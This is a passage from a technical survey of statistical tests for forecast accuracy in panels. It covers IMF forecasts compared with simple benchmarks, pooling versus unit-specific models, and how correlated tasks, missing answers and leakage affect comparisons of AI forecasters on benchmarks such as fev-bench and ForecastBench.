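| Countries outside the OECD | 0.65 | 1.21 | −0.14 |
| All countries | 0.45 | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| p-value, overall null | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| p-value, group null (three groups) | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Under absolute loss, the random walk was more accurate on average, but its advantage came entirely from countries outside the OECD before the financial crisis. The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is because they come from the normal distribution. With the t distribution, and assuming no correlation over time, they would be about 0.11 for the whole period and 0.07 for 1991–2006.

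For 2009–2019, C3 depends heavily on how the countries are grouped. With two groups, OECD and non-OECD, it is 0.30, far from significant. Making the G7 a separate group raises it to 9.87, above the chi-squared threshold of 7.81. But that threshold is unreliable with only 11 dates. If the date averages are normal and uncorrelated over time, the correct threshold for three groups is 16.8, and the p-value is 0.14 instead of 0.02. The same correction raises the p-value for 1991–2006 from 0.07 to 0.17.

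Under squared loss, the random walk is still more accurate on average across all countries, but the test statistic is only 0.50. Accounting for shared shocks changes the result for the group null. With three groups over the full period, the test that assumes independent countries rejects the null (p = 0.02), while C3 does not (p = 0.21).

Even without the five excluded countries, a few extreme errors probably dominate the squared losses. For OECD countries outside the G7, the mean squared-error differential is −397 squared percentage points, in the IMF's favour. A single random-walk error of about 500 percentage points would produce that average over 22 countries and 29 years. Under absolute loss, the same error would move the group's average by only 0.8 points.

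The importance of shared shocks also changed over time. Under absolute loss, the statistics with and without the assumption of independence are 2.15 and 2.02 before the crisis, so the 127 countries were worth about 110 independent ones. From 2009 to 2019 the statistics are −1.59 and −0.45, which implies only about ten. Large misses specific to one country probably dominated the 1990s, and once they had become rare, shared movements in inflation accounted for more of the remaining variation. (With 11 dates, the second estimate is very rough.)

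### Why the IMF beats one simple forecast but not the other

The two studies appear to conflict because the IMF's next-year inflation forecasts beat an autoregression by a wide margin but did no better than a random walk, which looks like an even simpler method.

The random walk probably has an advantage partly because it adapts faster when inflation falls permanently. Suppose inflation in a country averaged 100% from 1985 to 1994 and then settled at 10%. An autoregression estimated on the earlier years, with a coefficient of 0.5, predicts 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 55%. The random walk predicts 10%. An IMF forecast of 13% is far better than the autoregression's and slightly worse than the random walk's. Many developing countries brought inflation down in the 1990s, and the random walk's advantage comes from developing countries in those years.

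The samples also differ. Akgun and colleagues start in 1991 and require a complete record for every country, while the earlier study's comparison with the autoregression starts in 1995 and allows gaps. Akgun and colleagues say the earlier study covers 86 countries, but that is the number in its comparison with Consensus, and the regional groups in its comparison with the autoregression add up to 182.

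The result also excludes four countries where the random walk had failed badly. Leaving them out improved the random walk's record relative to the IMF's, so the result does not cover the cases where relying on a random walk is riskiest.

Qu and colleagues used only squared loss. Under that loss, Akgun and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the IMF's forecasts and the random walk. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the IMF's forecasts can be more accurate than the autoregression and about as accurate as the random walk.

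### Unequal information

A forecaster who publishes later knows more, and none of the tests corrects for this. In the table, the target year is 2010.

| Comparison | Information behind the IMF forecast | Information behind the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus Economics | April or October | Survey from the same month |
| OECD, growth | April 2009 | June 2009 |
| Autoregression | April or October 2009 | Outcome for the whole of 2009 |
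| Random walk, inflation | April 2009 | Last year's inflation; the paper does not specify which year |

The autoregression has the clearest advantage because it uses the outcome for 2009, which statistical offices publish well into 2010. This makes it more impressive than it looks when the IMF beats the autoregression, and the IMF's failure to beat it clearly with the April growth forecasts is weak evidence against those forecasts. If the random walk also uses the 2009 outcome, the same advantage could explain some of its success.

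The OECD made its forecasts about two months after the IMF. (The 2022 version of the paper dates the IMF forecasts to July, which would reverse the order, but the later version gives April, which matches the IMF's publication schedule.) The extra time probably had little effect, since even six extra months at this horizon only modestly improved the IMF's own growth forecasts for advanced economies.

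Timing matters more for the inflation forecasts from the IMF and Consensus, because current-year forecasts improve quickly as new data arrive. Qu and colleagues match the two sources by month but do not compare their cut-off dates for new information. If the IMF's cut-off was a few weeks later, some of its advantage could come from newer data. Newer data are unlikely to explain all of it, since they should also have helped in advanced economies, where the IMF was no more accurate than Consensus.

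## Comparing models that were estimated from the panel itself

An analyst can test the IMF's forecasts as given. If the analyst instead fits two models and compares their forecasts, errors in the estimated parameters also contribute to the forecast errors. A good model may then forecast badly because the record is too short to estimate it well. This matters most when choosing whether to fit one model to all units or a separate model to each.

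### Two different questions

An analyst may want to know which model would forecast better if the parameters of both models were known exactly, for example to learn whether interest rates help to predict inflation. West (1996) developed the theory for this question, and Clark and McCracken extended it to nested models, where one model is a special case of the other.

A forecaster choosing a method, however, usually needs to know which one forecasts better when its parameters are estimated from the available data. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) presents tests designed to answer this question, and they allow both models to be misspecified.

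A simple example shows how the answers can differ. A series has mean $\mu$ and independent normal errors with variance $\sigma^2$. Forecast 1 is always zero, and forecast 2 is the average of the last $R$ observations. The first model is nested in the second, because it is the second model with its mean set to zero. If the mean were known, the expected loss differential would be $\mu^2$, so the larger model would be better whenever $\mu$ is not zero. Estimating the mean adds $\sigma^2/R$ to the squared error of forecast 2, which gives

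$$E(d_t) = \mu^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{R}.$$

With $\sigma=1$ and 40 observations, estimating the mean improves the forecast only if the mean exceeds 0.16 in absolute value. If the mean is 0.1, the larger model is correct but the smaller one forecasts better.

### Why nested models break the standard test

For the first question, the null hypothesis is $\mu=0$, which makes the two models the same. If their parameters were known, their forecasts would be identical at every date, and the Diebold-Mariano statistic would be zero divided by zero. With estimated parameters the statistic is defined, but it consists entirely of estimation error. If the estimation sample grows along with the evaluation sample, the statistic's numerator and denominator both shrink, and their ratio does not approach a normal distribution.

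The statistic is also not centred on zero. With $\mu=0$, $\sigma=1$ and $R=40$, the expected loss differential is −0.025. Over 200 dates, the mean differential has a standard error of about 0.013, so the statistic is typically around −1.9. A two-sided 5% test would reject the true null hypothesis roughly half the time, in favour of the smaller model.

Clark and McCracken derived critical values for this case. Clark and West proposed a simpler correction, which adds the squared gap between the two forecasts back to the loss differential. In the example, the adjusted differential is $2y_t$ times the estimated mean, which averages zero when $\mu=0$. In a panel, the analyst can allow for shared shocks as usual, by averaging the adjusted differentials over units at each date and testing the resulting series.

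Estimation error is less of a problem when the models are not nested. It mainly adds to the variance of the mean loss differential, by an amount that depends on the relative lengths of the estimation and evaluation samples. Under squared loss with least-squares estimates, even this effect disappears in large samples, because the true parameters minimise the expected squared error, so small estimation errors hardly change it.

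### Comparing methods with a rolling window

Under the second question, the null hypothesis in the example is $\mu^2=\sigma^2/R$. Giacomini and White fix the length of the estimation window, so each forecast uses only the latest $R$ observations. Estimation error then never disappears, and the loss differential keeps a positive variance. Akgün and colleagues adopt the same scheme for panels and point out that it handles nested and non-nested models in the same way and requires no particular relation between $R$ and $T$. The scheme does not cover expanding windows, where each forecast uses more data than the last.

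If the analyst estimates the parameters only once, each model's forecasts all contain the same estimation error, which averaging over dates cannot remove. The analyst can then compare the two fitted models but not the methods that produced them.

Because rolling windows overlap, the loss differentials are correlated for up to $R$ dates. In the example with 40 observations and equally accurate methods, leaving out these autocovariances makes the standard error 22% too large, so a nominal 5% test rejects less than 2% of the time.

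Akgün and colleagues' exchange-rate results fit this calculation. The no-change forecast is nested in their AR(1), which estimates two parameters from 60 months of data. If neither parameter helps, the AR(1) should lose by about 2/60, or 0.033, in units of each currency's variance. It lost by 0.036 for the group of 68 mostly floating currencies.

Giacomini and White also test a conditional null, under which nobody could predict from past data which forecast will be more accurate. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* shows that this null cannot hold with a rolling window. In the example, if the current estimate of the mean is $m$, the expected differential at the next date is $m(2\mu-m)$, which is zero only if $m$ is exactly 0 or $2\mu$. The objection does not affect the null of equal accuracy on average, which holds when $\mu^2=\sigma^2/R$.

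### One model for all units or one for each

Whether to pool depends on the same trade-off. Suppose $y_{it}=\beta_i x_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$, where the errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and the predictor has a mean square of 1 in every unit. Forecast 1 uses a separate slope for each unit, estimated from $R$ dates. Forecast 2 uses one slope, estimated from all $n$ units.

Each separate slope estimate has a variance of $\sigma^2/R$. If the units are independent, the pooled estimate has a variance of only $\sigma^2/(nR)$, but it estimates the average slope, so its forecasts are biased for any unit whose slope differs from the average. Let $\sigma_\beta^2$ be the variance of the true slopes across units. For a typical value of the predictor, the mean squared errors are

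$$\text{unit models: } \sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{R}, \qquad \text{pooled model: } \sigma^2+\sigma_\beta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{nR}.$$

The expected loss differential is therefore

$$E(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma^2}{R}\left(1-\frac1n\right)-\sigma_\beta^2 .$$

Pooling gives more accurate forecasts if the true slopes vary less than the estimation error in a single unit's slope. With $K$ coefficients per unit, the contribution of estimation error rises to about $K\sigma^2/R$, which favors pooling more in larger models.

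In an invented panel of 1,000 firms with $\sigma=1$, half the firms have a slope of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, so $\sigma_\beta^2=0.01$. The table shows how much each method adds to the unavoidable mean squared error of 1.

| Dates used for estimation | Unit models | Pooled model | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

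With 20 dates, the pooled model adds a fifth as much error as the unit models, even though the slope is 50% larger in one half of the firms than in the other. With 200 dates, the unit models are better. The last column is for a weighted average of the two forecasts, with a weight of $\sigma_\beta^2/(\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma^2/R)$ on the unit forecast. Averaging helps most when the two methods are about equally accurate.

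Shared shocks weaken the case for pooling. If the errors of any two units have correlation $r$ and their predictors have correlation $r_x$, the variance of the pooled slope becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nR}\left[1+(n-1)\,r\,r_x\right].$$

When both correlations are 0.5, the slope estimate from the 1,000 firms is only about as precise as one from four independent firms. With 20 dates, the pooled model then adds 0.022 instead of 0.010, still less than the 0.050 that the unit models add.

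### Unequal slopes do not rule out pooling

Researchers often test whether all the slopes are equal and pool only if the test does not reject. The test compares the variance of the estimated slopes with $\sigma^2/R$, the variance that estimation error alone would produce. In the example with 20 dates, the two variances are about 0.06 and 0.05. With 1,000 firms, the test correctly rejects equal slopes 99% of the time, even though the pooled model forecasts better.

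Pooling improves forecasts until the variance of the estimated slopes reaches $2\sigma^2/R$, or 0.10. Adding units makes the test more sensitive but barely changes this threshold. With 1,000 firms, the test rejects half the time when the true slope variance is only 7% of the threshold. Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, therefore warn that in large panels such tests lead researchers to avoid pooling even when it would help.

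Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2022), in *Forecasting With Panel Data*, propose a test with the appropriate threshold. Let $g_i$ be the gap between the forecast for unit $i$ from its own slope and the forecast from the average of all the estimated slopes, and let $v_i$ be the estimation variance of the unit's own forecast. The statistic is

$$PF=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{g_i^2}{2v_i}-1\right).$$

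If the two methods are equally accurate, the test statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Large positive values favour the unit models. In the example, its expected value is about −8.9, which strongly favours pooling. The test assumes normal errors, normally distributed slopes and independent units. In the paper's simulations, choosing a method with this test gave accuracy close to that of the better method.

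### House prices, inflation and stock returns

In the final version of the paper (2026), Pesaran and colleagues compare pooled, individual and combined forecasts for two US panels. One contains quarterly house-price inflation in 362 metropolitan areas, with 128 forecasts for each. The other contains monthly inflation for 187 components of the consumer price index, with up to 599 forecasts for each. All the models are estimated on rolling windows of 60 observations, so the comparison is between forecasting methods, including their estimation error.

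The table covers pooling, combination and empirical Bayes. Empirical Bayes pulls each unit's estimates towards the average estimate, more strongly when they are noisy. Forecast 1 comes from the unit models, so positive test statistics favour the method in the row. The last column gives the number of units for which that method was significantly better or worse at the 5% level.

| Data and method | Mean squared error relative to unit models | Units where it beat the unit model | Panel Diebold-Mariano | Significantly better / worse |
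|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, pooled | 0.92 | 61% | 9.5 | 60 / 6 |
| House prices, combination | 0.92 | 94% | 22.9 | 189 / 0 |
| House prices, empirical Bayes | 0.90 | 94% | 24.6 | 209 / 2 |
| Consumer prices, pooled | 0.88 | 44% | 8.0 | 35 / 60 |
| Consumer prices, combination | 0.93 | 73% | 11.7 | 56 / 23 |
| Consumer prices, empirical Bayes | 0.89 | 98% | 11.3 | 134 / 0 |

For consumer prices, the pooled model was much more accurate on average but less accurate for most components. If the methods were equally accurate for every component, chance alone would produce only about five significant results in each direction. Some components therefore gain from pooling and others lose, and the tests for unknown groups could help identify which ones.

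The average probably favours pooling because volatile components dominate the squared errors. These components also have the largest estimation error, $K\sigma^2/R$, and the most influence on the pooled coefficients. The 2022 version, which used a somewhat different sample of 202 components, instead reported the median ratio of the two methods' errors, which gives volatile components no extra influence. The pooled model was 8–11% worse than the unit models by that measure.

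Pesaran and colleagues compared eight methods and found that the combination and empirical Bayes forecasts were almost never the least accurate. The unit models were the least accurate for 57% of metropolitan areas and 44% of the price components. The pooled model was the least accurate for another 40% of the price components.

In simulations, the ranking depends on the length of the record. The next table gives mean squared errors relative to those of the unit models for 100 units whose predictors are one standard deviation from their mean.

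| Differences between units | Pooled: 20, 50, 100 dates | Combination: 20, 50, 100 dates |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts only | 0.74, 1.00, 1.07 | 0.81, 0.95, 0.99 |
| Intercepts and slopes, moderate | 0.87, 1.16, 1.24 | 0.83, 0.96, 0.99 |
| Intercepts and slopes, large | 1.05, 1.46, 1.57 | 0.86, 0.98, 1.00 |

The current values of the predictors matter too. For a unit model with an intercept and one predictor, estimation error adds

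$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R}\left[1+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{s_x^2}\right],$$

where $\bar x$ and $s_x^2$ are the predictor's mean and variance in the estimation window. The cost is lowest when the predictor is at its mean. In the house-price data, the pooled model's mean squared error was 16% higher than that of the unit models when the predictors were close to their means, although pooling won overall. This is not a general rule, because in the simulations the pooled model was better than the unit models or about equal to them when the predictors were at their means.

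Stock returns, which only the 2022 version covers, are an extreme case. Pesaran and colleagues predicted the monthly returns of 23,121 US stocks from each stock's own recent returns, using 120 months of data for each estimate. The typical unit model had a mean squared error 1.4% higher than a forecast equal to the stock's historical average return, while the pooled model's was 0.2% lower. The predictor is so weak that differences in slopes between stocks hardly change the forecasts, but errors in estimating the slopes do.

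Wang, Zhang and Paap (2019), in *To pool or not to pool*, also conclude that no single estimator is best in every setting. Their own estimator, which averages over different degrees of pooling, did best except in extreme cases, where it still performed reasonably well.

### A confidence interval for the gain from pooling

Kutta and colleagues estimate how much pooling improves or worsens forecast accuracy, and give a confidence interval for the estimate. Their method needs no evaluation period because it calculates the expected errors from the estimation sample.

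The calculation starts with $\hat G$, the average squared gap between the unit forecasts and the pooled forecasts. This gap has two sources, the estimation variance $V$ of the unit models and the squared bias $B$ of the pooled model, so $\hat G$ estimates $V+B$. The gain from pooling is $V-B$, since the pooled model's own variance is negligible in a large panel with weak dependence. The analyst therefore estimates $V$ separately from the residuals and calculates $2\hat V-\hat G$. The interval is

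$$2\hat V-\hat G\;\pm\; z_{1-\alpha/2}\,\frac{\hat\tau}{\sqrt n\,R},$$

where $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval and $\hat\tau$ measures the sampling variation of the squared gaps. (Kutta and colleagues print the formula with $\alpha$ in place of $\alpha/2$, which would turn a 95% interval into a 90% one.)

For the 1,000 firms with 20 dates, $\hat V$ is about 0.05 and $\hat G$ about 0.06, so the estimated gain from pooling is 0.04. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.035 to 0.045. This is clear evidence in favour of pooling, even though a test would almost always reject equal slopes in this panel.

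The theory rests on several assumptions:

- The predictors are independent of all the errors. This rules out lagged outcomes, and so excludes the models for house prices and consumer prices above.
- The errors may be correlated over time and between units, but the correlation has to fade quickly in both directions. The errors' variance must not depend on the predictors.
- The slopes differ by amounts of order $1/\sqrt R$ at most, which is the range where the two methods are close competitors.
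- The number of units grows more slowly than the square of the number of dates.

Kutta and colleagues simulated 5,000 panels for each setting, with five predictors. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true difference when the panel had 500 units.

| Design | 10 dates | 15 dates | 20 dates | 30 dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slopes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Different slopes | 97% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
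| Equal slopes, errors with autoregressive coefficient 0.3 | 93% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Different slopes, errors with autoregressive coefficient 0.3 | 94% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Equal slopes, separate intercepts | 36% | 78% | 94% | 99% |
| Different slopes, separate intercepts | 63% | 90% | 94% | 95% |

The interval is reliable with about 30 dates, but with 10 it can fail badly if each unit has its own intercept, as most panel models allow. When the slopes are equal, the interval is often wider than necessary, because noise in the estimated slopes looks like real variation. If the slopes are equal and the error variance depends on a predictor, coverage falls to 74% for 500 units and 60 dates, although an adjusted variance estimate corrects this.

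These designs leave out two important cases. One is when the two methods are close in accuracy, since the slopes were either equal or far apart (1 in half the units and 2 in the rest). The other is when errors are dependent across units.

Common shocks would be a serious problem for the interval. They push the unit estimates and the pooled estimate in the same direction, which narrows the gap between the forecasts and makes $\hat G$ too small. They also make the pooled model's own variance too large to ignore. If the errors and the predictors in the panel of 1,000 firms both have a correlation of 0.5 between firms, the true gain from pooling is about 0.028, but the estimate $2\hat V-\hat G$ averages about 0.053. Adding firms does not reduce this bias. For panels with strong common shocks or lagged outcomes among the predictors, the panel Diebold-Mariano test on rolling-window forecasts is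 safer if the record is long enough for an evaluation period.

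## Comparing AI forecasters on benchmark collections

Developers of general forecasting models usually compare them on benchmarks, which collect tasks or questions from many sources. A benchmark is a panel whose units are series, tasks or questions. Comparisons often treat these units as independent, although many use the same data or depend on the same events.

An earlier comparison of machine-learning methods avoided this problem by averaging over units. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) compared 13 ways of predicting the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 US stocks. It used the panel Diebold-Mariano test with squared loss, which reduced more than a million forecasts per method to 360 monthly averages. Neural networks were significantly more accurate than linear methods, but not than methods based on decision trees.

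This approach works only when the units share dates. A benchmark that mixes hourly electricity prices with yearly tourism figures has no common date to average over, so analysts have to account for dependence in other ways.

### Time-series benchmarks

Time-series foundation models learn from large collections of series and can then forecast a new series without further training. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark for them, with 97 tasks from 55 datasets. Another benchmark, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), has 100 tasks from 96 datasets. A task is a dataset with a given frequency, forecast horizon and error measure.

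In fev-bench, the error $E_{rj}$ of model $j$ on task $r$ is an average over all series in the task and up to 20 test periods. For point forecasts, the error is MASE. The skill score then compares the model with a seasonal naive forecast, whose error is $E_{r0}$, over all $R$ tasks:

$$S_j = 1-\exp\left(\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r0}}\right).$$

This is one minus a geometric mean of error ratios. Every task has the same weight, whether it contains one series or 30,490. The benchmark also reports how often each model beats the others. GIFT-Eval also uses a geometric mean of relative errors, along with an average rank.

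To measure uncertainty, Shchur and colleagues draw a sample of 100 tasks with replacement, repeat this 1,000 times, and calculate a 95% interval for each pair of models. They keep all models' errors on a task together. In their probabilistic comparison, Amazon's Chronos-2 had a skill score of 47.3% and was significantly better than the other models. The difference between TiRex (42.6%) and TimesFM-2.5 (42.2%) was not significant. The leaderboard has since changed. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the leaderboard had 29 methods by September 2026, with TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 in the top five places.

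Not every comparison includes such intervals. For example, *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) reports bootstrap intervals for fev-bench but a table of scores without intervals for part of GIFT-Eval.

The fev-bench intervals are calculated as if the tasks were independent, but many share a data source with other tasks. Four tasks use one set of electricity-transformer data at different frequencies, six use UK COVID-19 data, and 15 come from one collection of cloud-monitoring data. Shchur and colleagues avoid using the same dataset at several horizons because this creates correlated tasks, but using it at several frequencies does too.

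If tasks from the same source count as one group, the 100 tasks form about 37 groups. Let $m_g$ be the number of tasks in group $g$ and $r$ the correlation between loss differentials within a group. With equal variances and independent groups, the variance of the mean is larger than under independence by a factor of

$$1+r\left(\frac{\sum_g m_g^2}{\sum_g m_g}-1\right).$$

For fev-bench, the ratio of sums is about 5. The 100 tasks would be equivalent to about 56 independent ones at a correlation of 0.2 and about 33 at a correlation of 0.5, so the intervals would have to be 1.3 or 1.7 times as wide, respectively. Shchur and colleagues found nearly the same ranking when they gave every domain or every frequency group equal weight. This suggests that the ranking does not depend much on the weights, but reweighting does not correct the intervals for the correlation.

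### Question benchmarks

In question benchmarks, forecasters estimate the probability of an event, such as a company filing for a stock-market listing by a certain date. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind for language models. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

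Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and the other half are automatically generated questions about data series such as stock prices. The overall score gives the two halves equal weight. Since March 2026, the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, which is $100(1-\sqrt{\overline{BS}})$, where $\overline{BS}$ is the mean Brier score. A mean Brier score of 0.25 gives an index of 50, and 0.04 gives 80.

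Many ForecastBench questions are related. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a count of 6,402 questions, of which 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and 509 from Yahoo's stock data. An escalating war or a fall in the stock market can decide many of these questions at once.

The main comparison on ForecastBench is between AI systems and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported bootstrap tests of equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These large p-values do not show that the AI systems and superforecasters are equally accurate.

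*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 forecasters against the market price that ForecastBench supplies with each market question. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate. Dominus resampled individual questions, so the confidence intervals do not account for dependence between questions about the same event and are probably too narrow.

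### What to resample

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions about 50 events, with ten questions per event. The loss differentials for questions about the same event have a correlation of 0.5, and different events are independent. Using the effective-number formula within each event, the 500 questions carry as much information as

$$\frac{500}{1+(10-1)\times0.5}=\frac{500}{5.5}\approx 91$$

independent questions. If the mean difference in Brier scores is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.15, a test that treats all 500 questions as independent has a statistic of 2.98. The correct statistic is 1.27. If the two models were equally accurate, the first test would find a significant difference 40% of the time.

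A bootstrap can account for this if the analyst draws whole events, each with all ten of its questions, just as the reality check draws whole dates. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resampled mean differentials.

The same method works for other groups:

| What to resample | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks or questions | Luck in which items the benchmark includes | Any dependence between items |
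| Source datasets | Repeated use of the same data | Shocks that affect several sources |
| Events | Counting one election or war many times | Wider shocks that affect several events |
| Dates | Shocks that affect many items in the same period | Shocks that last into other periods |

If sources and dates both matter, the analyst can add the variance from grouping by source to the variance from grouping by date, then subtract the variance from grouping by each combination of source and date, which the sum counts twice. Each date group should cover enough time to keep most overlapping forecasts together. ForecastBench, for instance, publishes a new round every two weeks, but questions from neighbouring rounds can depend on the same later event.

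All of these methods need many groups. With only five or ten dates, the t-test on date averages is safer than a bootstrap. A few very large groups also cause problems. If one election decides 100 of the 500 questions and the other 400 are unrelated, the same correlation of 0.5 leaves about 46 effective questions, about half as many as with 50 events of ten questions each. A bootstrap cannot reliably measure the effect of that election, because the data contain only one outcome of it.

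Paleka and colleagues warn that such events can also reward gambling. Suppose an election with two equally likely winners decides all 100 questions on a test. A forecaster who answers 50% every time has a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain gets a perfect score of 0 half the time and a 1 otherwise, so the gambler is the worse forecaster, with an average of 0.5. When the gambler's candidate wins, the gambler leads by 0.25 on every question, so a bootstrap by question gives an interval of zero width around that lead. With many gamblers in a competition, one of them will probably finish first.

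Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend several separate test periods. The periods need different forecast dates as well as different resolution dates, so that the outcome of the same election is not unknown in every period.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, proposed in 2024 to reduce the weight of related questions instead. In a group of $N$ logically related questions, each gets a weight of

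$$\frac{\log_2(N+1)}{N+1}.$$

Three related questions count as 1.5, and 64 count as about six. The standard error is then the weighted standard deviation divided by the square root of the total weight. Under the effective-number formula, these weights correspond to a correlation of 0.89 for a pair of questions, 0.5 for a group of three, and only 0.15 for a group of 64. Resampling by event estimates the dependence from the data, but a small tournament may have too few events for this.

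The weights changed the Metaculus rankings substantially. One bot fell from 18th to 36th place despite making more than 100 forecasts. Another rose from 13th to 6th, partly because its three poor forecasts about geomagnetic storms now counted together as 1.5 questions.

### When models answer different questions

Models often skip questions, fail on some tasks or enter a benchmark late. Averages over whatever each model answered can then be misleading, as in this invented example:

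| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 questions, score 0.05 | 10 questions, score 0.25 | 0.070 |
| Model B | 10 questions, score 0.04 | 90 questions, score 0.22 | 0.202 |

Model B is better on both kinds of question but has a much worse average. The simplest solution is to compare the models only on questions that both answered. If these are ten easy and ten hard questions, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.13.

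In spring 2026, Metaculus used this method to compare a team of ten leading bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 shared questions. The bots' average score relative to the professionals was −1.25 (95% interval: −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy. In the previous tournament, in the second quarter of 2025, the bot team's score was −20.03.

Comparisons on shared questions are biased in favour of a model that skips the questions it would answer badly, and their results apply only to the shared set. In the 2024 tournament, one bot ranked 40th among bots but first in the comparison with professionals, partly because the professionals had not answered a question on which the bot did extremely badly.

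A second method estimates the difficulty of each question. In a two-way model, the Brier score of forecaster $m$ on question $i$ is

$$BS_{im}=\alpha_m+\gamma_i+\varepsilon_{im},$$

where $\alpha_m$ measures the forecaster's average loss, $\gamma_i$ measures the question's difficulty and $\varepsilon_{im}$ is noise. With only two forecasters, this gives the same result as a comparison on shared questions, because the difficulty term fits every unshared question perfectly. With more forecasters, indirect comparisons become possible. If A and B share no questions but model C answered all of them, the analyst can compare each of them with C.

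This assumes that one model's advantage over another is the same on easy and hard questions. In the example, B's advantage over A is 0.01 on easy questions and 0.03 on hard ones. If C is as accurate as A, the indirect comparison gives B an advantage of 0.028 over C, because most of B's questions are hard. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, the advantage would be 0.02. The method is also biased if forecasters choose questions they expect to do well on.

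ForecastBench needs such an adjustment because superforecasters answered its questions only once, in July 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that the benchmark estimates difficulty with a two-way model for the automatic questions and with the market's own Brier score for market questions. The adjusted score subtracts the question's difficulty and, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out, adds back the average difficulty:

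$$ABS_{im}=BS_{im}-\gamma_i+\bar\gamma .$$

On the 57 resolved market questions from 2024, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173, where negative values are better. Cassi's difference from the market was −0.0220, but on other questions.

Dominus found that the adjustment favors forecasters with harder questions, because when the market's Brier score rises by 1 unit, the average forecaster's rises by only 0.674. The market's average score was 0.1003 on the humans' questions and 0.0769 over all questions. For an average forecaster, this difference would create an artificial advantage of $0.326\times(0.1003-0.0769)\approx0.008$, more than the gap of 0.005 between Cassi and the superforecasters. However, the bias seems to be much smaller for good forecasters. When Dominus used only the 90 forecasters who matched or beat the market,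 and adjusted for the range of market prices on the humans' questions, the superforecasters' score changed by less than 0.001. This estimate is probably closer to the truth, because a market's Brier score reflects surprising outcomes as well as difficulty.

Another weakness of the human comparison is that all the human forecasts come from one date. The data therefore cannot show how much the superforecasters' accuracy varies over time, and no difficulty adjustment can fix this. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly objects to comparing improving AI systems with a single human result from 2024, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

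The published index is also hard to compare across dates. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their difference from the market stayed the same. The index fell because $\bar\gamma$, the average difficulty in the adjusted score, rose as more questions resolved.

A third option is to fill in missing results. ForecastBench treats a missing forecast as 50% and requires models to answer at least 95% of questions. For a model with an average Brier score of 0.08, missing 5% of the questions raises the average by about 0.009. If a model fails on a task, fev-bench uses the seasonal naive forecast's error. If a model's developers report training it on a task's data, fev-bench uses the error of Chronos-Bolt, an older model, for that task.

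This replacement can penalize a strong model. TimesFM-2.5 had replaced scores on 10 of the 100 tasks. If Chronos-Bolt did about as well on those tasks as on the rest, TimesFM-2.5 had a skill score of about 42.6% on the other 90. That would put it level with TiRex, so the penalty would be about as large as the gap between the two models. Shchur and colleagues prefer replacing scores to dropping tasks because all models are still compared on the same tasks, and the benchmark does not shrink when someone submits a model trained on part of it.

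### When the training data contain the same shock

Shared shocks can also bias the comparison itself. Suppose a model is trained on German stock prices from the COVID-19 crash and then tested on US stock prices for the same months. Its training data reflect the effect of the same crash, even though they include no US prices. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, call this indirect information leakage.

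A simple factor model shows how much a forecaster could gain from leakage. Suppose a common shock causes a share $r$ of the variance of each series' forecast error, so that any two series have errors with a correlation of $r$. A model with data on many other series from the same dates can estimate the shock and reduce its mean squared error by up to the share $r$. The maximum reduction is $r^2$ if it has data on only one other series. With a correlation of 0.5, these limits are 50% and 25%. The same correlation also lowers the effective number of units.

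Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz with public-transport data from Madrid. Two models forecast metro ridership without training on any metro data. One had bus, road and train data only up to the start of the test period, while the other also had those series for the test period itself. The mean absolute error was 439 for the first model and 248 for the second, which is 43% lower.

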